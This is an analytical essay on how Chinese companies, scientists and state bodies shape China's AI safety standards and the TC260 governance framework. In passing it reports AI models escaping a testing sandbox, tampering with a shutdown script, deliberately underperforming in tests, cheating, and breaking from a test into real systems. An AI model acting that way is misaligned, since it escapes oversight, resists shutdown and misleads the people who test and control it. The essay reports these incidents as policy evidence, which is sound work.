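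Chinese developers have nevertheless seen some of these dangers already. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox from Britain's AI Security Institute, and DeepSeek published its own account of cheating agents in the same month as Xu's remarks. Even if Xu and Qian are right about the most serious risks, it doesn't follow that Chinese companies should speed up. They could read about American incidents, as TC260 did, and prepare for similar ones before building equally capable models, but going faster would leave them less time to prepare.

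Other analysts put more weight on competition. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Guardian that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because Beijing regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty and has spent years narrowing the gap. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also expects China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place.

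Competition best explains the foreign ministry's reply, because Amodei had said he wanted to widen the American lead. It also fits Xu's call for Chinese companies to catch up. President Trump, too, had dismissed the proposal on competitive grounds the day before Guo did, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". But Wagner's account, unlike competition, explains why TC260 described the dangers in such detail. Officials could share some of Amodei's fears and still refuse to let him decide how fast China develops AI.

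### Xi Jinping in Washington

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, ten days after Guo's reply. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi told Trump that AI must be kept under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology. These positions reversed the roles that the foreign ministry's reply had suggested. Xi had already used the phrase about human control in his Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, so Amodei's essay can't be its source.

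On 26 September the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026). They also planned another high-level exchange by November on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, as *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's state media did not immediately adopt the new term, and Xinhua was still using "AI" in October.

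Thorbecke doubts that the channel will prevent much, because governments would use it only after something had gone wrong. She recalls that Beijing declined an American call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. She would prefer companies and researchers in the two countries to exchange safety information directly. That would let Chinese developers learn about the risks Xu described without first building models powerful enough to produce them.

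## How companies and researchers take part in writing the state documents

In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 writes that professional institutions, research institutes and companies helped to compile the document under CAC's guidance. The state's language therefore can't be cleanly separated from the companies'. If Alibaba's engineers, for example, helped to write a phrase that Alibaba's executives later repeat, the executives aren't simply echoing the state.

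### How TC260 makes a document

State bodies decide which AI standards China needs. In the industry ministry's (MIIT's) *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), four of these bodies, including MIIT and the Party office that also serves as CAC, explained how the country should write such standards. TC260 added its own list of planned safety standards in January 2025.

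The national standards administration then has to approve a project for a formal national standard, as it did in July 2026 for the mandatory standard on agents. After that, TC260 needs people to write the text. SESEC reports that when TC260 began work on grading AI risks in September 2025, it invited outside experts to help draft a standard called "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application". Drafting is probably a company's best chance to influence a standard, because it can send an engineer before the wording is settled. Since March 2026 TC260 has also had a working group for AI safety, which would be the obvious place for such drafting.

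TC260 publishes drafts for comment, so companies outside the drafting group can still object. According to Zhang and colleagues, the draft guide to AI emergencies came out in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025, which left nine months for changes. TC260's secretariat issues practice guides like this one itself, while national standards go back to the standards administration for approval.

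The Framework is less formal than either, and the state picks the participants. According to CAC's notice on version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) organised the institutions and companies that wrote it. TC260 says it did the same for version 3.0. CAC guided the work on both versions and released each at its own event. Companies can therefore contribute a good deal to the drafting, but officials control how the process starts and how the result is released.

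### The companies on the lists

Framework 1.0 has no acknowledgements, so its text doesn't show which companies, if any, helped. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements of 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, along with research laboratories, universities and technical organisations close to the government. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in a state newspaper, describes the companies as "leading enterprises". Framework 3.0 also ends with a page of acknowledgements, but its preface mentions companies only as a group.

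TC260's lesser-known documents show more about who drafts them. Its early safety requirements for generative AI and the national standard it proposed on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, both name companies among the drafters. So does its January 2026 draft guide to the safe use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026).

| TC260 text | Companies named include | Other drafters include |
|---|---|---|
| Early requirements for generative AI | Baidu, Baichuan, Alibaba Cloud | CNCERT, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
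| GB/T 45654-2025 | Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Kuaishou | CNCERT, Fudan University |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Alibaba, Huawei | Research laboratories, universities |
| Draft guide to AI applications, January 2026 | Volcano Engine, Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant | CNCERT, a CAC data centre, two state banks |

Alibaba is on all four lists. The January 2026 list doesn't name DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot, although it ends with "and others". Large companies probably have an advantage because they can spare staff for committee work.

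GB/T 45654-2025 matters most to companies because they use it to prepare for CAC's security assessment. Baidu and Alibaba therefore helped write a test that their own models have to pass. If Baidu's internal documents used the standard's risk categories, it would be hard to tell whether Baidu had copied the state or the state had adopted some of Baidu's existing practice.

TC260 names 51 people as the main drafters of the January 2026 guide but does not say where each one works. Other lists suggest where a few of them work. Two months earlier, Peng Juntao of Alibaba and Liu Jiaqi of Huawei had contributed to the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a report on AI standards around the world. TC260's list includes both names, in the same Chinese characters, and both companies. It also includes a Wang Zhiwei, which is the name of the CAC centre's division head who later explained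 Framework 3.0 on television. The same few specialists seem to move from one drafting group to the next. If they also advise their companies on safety policies, official terms could reach company documents without a government order.

A company on such a list may not have written any of the document. The January draft lists 22 organisations, with the six technology companies last, after 14 institutes, centres and laboratories and the two banks. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body, comes first in all three lists that give an order. A company might join to get early warning of a new rule, or because membership looks good to customers. It might also have argued unsuccessfully against a clause.

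The usual reply is that regulators depend on companies for technical knowledge. Sheehan and Singer expect China to rely on standards and model tests that officials develop jointly with leading technologists. They find that the government prefers these to burdensome new laws. A good standard on misbehaving agents would be hard to write without asking the developers who train them. DeepSeek knew that an agent had corrupted its file system because its engineers had to deal with the damage. If this reply is right, companies should have the most influence where TC260 needs facts that only developers have.

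### Joint reports, draft laws and seats in the legislature

Some companies write about AI risk with state institutes well before any official text appears. In December 2023, nine months before Framework 1.0, SenseTime and CAICT published *大模型可信赖研究报告*, a report on the trustworthiness of large models. Ant, Alibaba and Baidu contributed, and the researchers interviewed companies that build or use such models. The preface mentions security flaws, privacy leaks, attacks, bias, discrimination, infringement and abuse, all of which TC260 later covered in 1.0. The overlap is more likely to come from a shared source than from direct copying, because the preface also credits ethics guidelines from international organisations, and most people who wrote about AI in 2023 would have produced a similar list.

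Alibaba has also worked on foreign policy. It wrote *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft "Chinese approach" to global AI governance, with a Tsinghua University institute headed by Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Few companies elsewhere would put their name to a national position like this. In July 2024 the research institutes of Alibaba and Tencent, together with Huawei and SenseTime, helped found a network for talks on AI safety. Its leaflet, *西岸对话* (2024), lists agility as one of its four principles. TC260 promised "agile governance" two months later, but the term was already so common in technology policy that this is little evidence of the network's influence.

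Companies can also contribute through the World Internet Conference's AI safety programme, led by Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. People from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the conference's 2025 report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, and staff from 360, Ant, Baidu and Huawei joined them for the next report in 2026. None of these companies had anyone in the writing group in either year.

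The 2025 report lists poor interpretability, weak robustness and vulnerability to attack as "inherent" risks, and then covers risks "at the application level". These are TC260's categories, so the programme took at least as much from the state documents as it contributed to them. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report goes beyond the Framework in one respect. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers set capability thresholds before deployment and keep the option of shutting a system down. The companies' safety pledge contains no such thresholds. The 2026 report came out two months after Framework 3.0, so it could only influence a later edition.

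Scholars have also drafted legislation. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), and Concordia AI organised the English translation. The legislature itself took a much smaller step in October 2025, adding a single article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

Executives such as Lei Jun of Xiaomi and Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek sit in the legislature and can submit proposals at its yearly session. A proposal with a name and a date would be easier to trace than a remark in a drafting group. But most of the detailed text on AI risk comes from TC260, so a company that wants to change a definition or a test would have more influence by sending an engineer there.

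### The scientists who founded CnAISDA

CnAISDA grew out of several years of contact between Chinese and foreign scientists. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace its origins to November 2023, when Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, the British and American governments announced their own safety institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese scientists said they would like China to have one too.

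Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the national institute, and some put up websites. In September 2024 Zeng Yi showed the United Nations a slide that mentioned a Chinese research network, and in February 2025 the network appeared in public at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It brought together existing universities and state-backed institutes instead of choosing one of the rival groups. Singer and colleagues list universities, government-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry as members, but no AI companies.

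CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own in mid-2025. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Fu Ying said it had government support but did not say which part of the government provided it. Singer and colleagues suggested that the planning commission might be the backer. IT之家 reported that one of the opening speakers at the association's meeting that July ran a centre under the commission, which fits this suggestion.

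The statement CnAISDA presented in Paris mixes official and international language. It opens by calling AI "a new area of human development", as TC260 did in Framework 1.0 and Xi did in the Global AI Governance Initiative. It also warns of "misuse, abuse, and malicious use", terms that appear in the same order in SESEC's copy of Framework 1.0. The scientists echoed the state in these phrases, but they also asked for scientific agreement on red lines and for ways to stop the spread of dangerous models, neither of which was in Framework 1.0.

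In the English version, the scientists want to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, they ask only for early warning about such systems and don't mention thresholds. The English name also puts safety before development, while the Chinese name puts development first. The founders seem to have tailored the wording to what each audience wanted to hear.

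Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA may have influenced what Xi told the Politburo two months after the Paris event, including his phrase about monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The timing fits, and people like Fu and Xue have the necessary access. Geopolitechs is more sceptical, arguing that much of the academic debate on AI governance has had limited influence on policy. It also expected China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization to take over CnAISDA's role abroad.

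The wording of Xi's phrase supports the sceptics, because his speechwriters could have found most of it in China's disaster planning. Chinese law already divides the response to any emergency into phases that include "monitoring and early warning" and then "response and rescue", as Zhang and colleagues explain. A national emergency plan from February 2025 also listed AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases. The scientists may still deserve some credit for the idea of treating AI as a possible disaster, because Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and others had called for AI "emergency preparedness" in September 2024. But TC260 asked for emergency plans and drills in Framework 1.0 that same month.

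### A proposal that TC260 has not adopted

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The framework is a good test of whether outside work influences the state documents, because it is detailed, it comes from Chinese organizations, and the Shanghai laboratory had already helped TC260 draft its requirements for generative AI.

The two organisations want developers to predict a model's capabilities before training it. Developers would do this using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. They would then test the model against the framework's yellow and red lines before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.

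In biology, for example, a model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The developer would test for this with two American sets of questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. If a model does well enough to cross a yellow line, the developer adds safeguards and examines it more closely before continuing. If later tests show that the model has crossed the red line, the developer may have to keep it private.

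Two months later, TC260 published Framework 2.0 with a different system, which mainly grades how people use AI, and it kept that system in 2026. Zhang and colleagues trace the Shanghai framework's basic method to the frontier safety policies of leading AI companies, most of them foreign. A Chinese state-backed laboratory has therefore adopted a method used mostly by foreign companies, but TC260 hasn't adopted it for the Framework's grading system.

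Two months may have been too short to add rules that could block companies' releases, but TC260 had more than a year before version 3.0. Neither the companies that help TC260 nor the officials who wanted growth had much reason to push for such rules, so the omission doesn't show who decided to leave them out.

### Phrases and findings that appeared elsewhere first

Some wording in the state texts appeared earlier outside the Politburo and TC260. The table lists the best candidates, with those responsible for the earlier text or event in the last column.

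| Wording or finding | Later state text | Earlier appearance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI always under human control | Xi's Initiative, 2023 | Ethical norms, 2021 | Experts advising a ministry |
| AI as a public good | Politburo summary, 2025 | Report on AI safety, July 2024 | Chinese academics |
| Models interfere with their own shutdown | Framework 3.0, 2026 | Palisade's tests of OpenAI's o3 | American researchers |
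| Models break out of a test and into real systems | Framework 3.0, 2026 | OpenAI incident, July 2026 | American company |
| Security risks of agents | Framework 3.0, 2026 | White paper, September 2025 | Chinese companies, police institute, universities |
| Open models make faults easier to find | Framework 3.0, in part | Fu Ying's article, February 2025 | Former diplomat at Tsinghua |

The best evidence that Chinese experts have shaped state language is the phrase "always under human control". An advisory committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, used it in ethical norms for AI published in 2021. Xi's Initiative used the phrase two years later, and TC260 put it into the Framework's principles by 2026. But the experts had this influence partly because they were already working for a ministry, and officials could have taken the phrase from earlier government documents.

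Singer's tracing of Xi's use of the "public good" idea in April 2025 to the Venice Statement of September 2024 is less convincing. Several Chinese institutions had already published a report on AI safety as a global public good in July 2024, with Xue as the lead drafter, so Xi's staff could have drawn on a Chinese source. Xi also applied the term to AI itself, which China wants to export, whereas Xue and his colleagues had applied it to AI safety, which benefits every country.

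Chinese companies have a stronger claim to have influenced what the state documents say about agents. China Telecom, Huawei and Ant released a white paper on the security of AI agents in September 2025, together with a research institute of the police ministry and several universities, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). The release took place at the same Cybersecurity Week where CAC released Framework 2.0. A year later, TC260 gave agents their own group of risks. AI security officials would very likely have known about the white paper, but by 2026 they could also draw on TC260's own report on agents and plenty of foreign work.

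### The models that disobeyed

The box on disobedient models in Framework 3.0 is the best place to check whether TC260 relies on information from companies. TC260 attributes the incidents to "relevant industry reports" (*yejie xiangguan baodao*) and names no company or model. The Chinese phrase could refer to a company's own report, a laboratory experiment or a trade press article.

The first incident likely comes from Palisade Research's experiment with OpenAI's o3, because the tampering with a shutdown script closely matches that experiment. CAICT had already described the experiment in Chinese, so TC260 didn't need to read the English original.

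The source for the models that deliberately did worse in tests is harder to trace. By June 2025, Singer and colleagues could cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of models that deceived people, pretended to share human values or got around oversight. Those reports are a looser match because TC260's account is about test scores, but deception during testing was a well-known subject at American laboratories. The last incident in the box, the break-in to real systems, sounds very much like what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

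Possible Chinese sources for the examples in Framework 3.0 fit less well. DeepSeek published its account of cheating agents in the same month as the framework, probably too late to be a source, and the account doesn't include the shutdown script. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test sandbox in August, but the sandbox belonged to a British government institute. The examples most likely came from foreign laboratories and researchers, and TC260 could have collected them without involving any Chinese developers.

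This weakens the argument that TC260 depends on companies for knowledge, because it seems to have used public reports on the subject developers know the most about. Possibly, though, engineers from Chinese companies told TC260 about similar incidents and it left them out to avoid embarrassing anyone. The engineers could then have persuaded TC260 to take the foreign reports seriously, and their influence wouldn't show in the wording.

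### Open models and the companies that release them

Chinese companies have more to gain from the Framework's treatment of open-source models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all release models that anyone can download, and Alibaba is in the acknowledgements of Framework 2.0. If companies had shaped this part of the text in their own interest, it would probably contain praise for openness, few requirements for developers and criticism of closed models.

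In version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 wanted to make AI technologies public "under open-source terms" and to develop chips, frameworks and software jointly. The measures in version 2.0 for the risks of open models required little of developers. In version 3.0, TC260 also criticised closed models because users can't adjust their safety mechanisms and these mechanisms account poorly for the situation. Hugging Face had made a similar complaint about restricted American models that summer.

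The earliest Chinese version of this defence came from Fu Ying rather than a company. In a Hong Kong newspaper in February 2025, she answered Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had warned that open releases of powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models might be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. TC260 made both points in 2026. Eric Xu made the transparency point three days after 3.0 came out, 19 months after Fu.

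Fu may have picked up the argument from developers, who had been making it around the world for years. The state also had its own reasons to favor open models, which spread quickly through the economy, make China less dependent on foreign suppliers and build goodwill abroad. So a text that suits Alibaba could also be what CAC wanted anyway. And the companies didn't get everything they wanted. TC260 now states that a developer can't repair every copy of an open model, which is awkward for a company that has just released one.

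TC260's working drafts could reveal more about companies' influence than its acknowledgements do. When it publishes a draft standard for comment and then a final version, anyone can compare the two to see which requirements became weaker and which companies would have objected to them. The mandatory standard on agents will be worth checking this way because companies will have to follow it.
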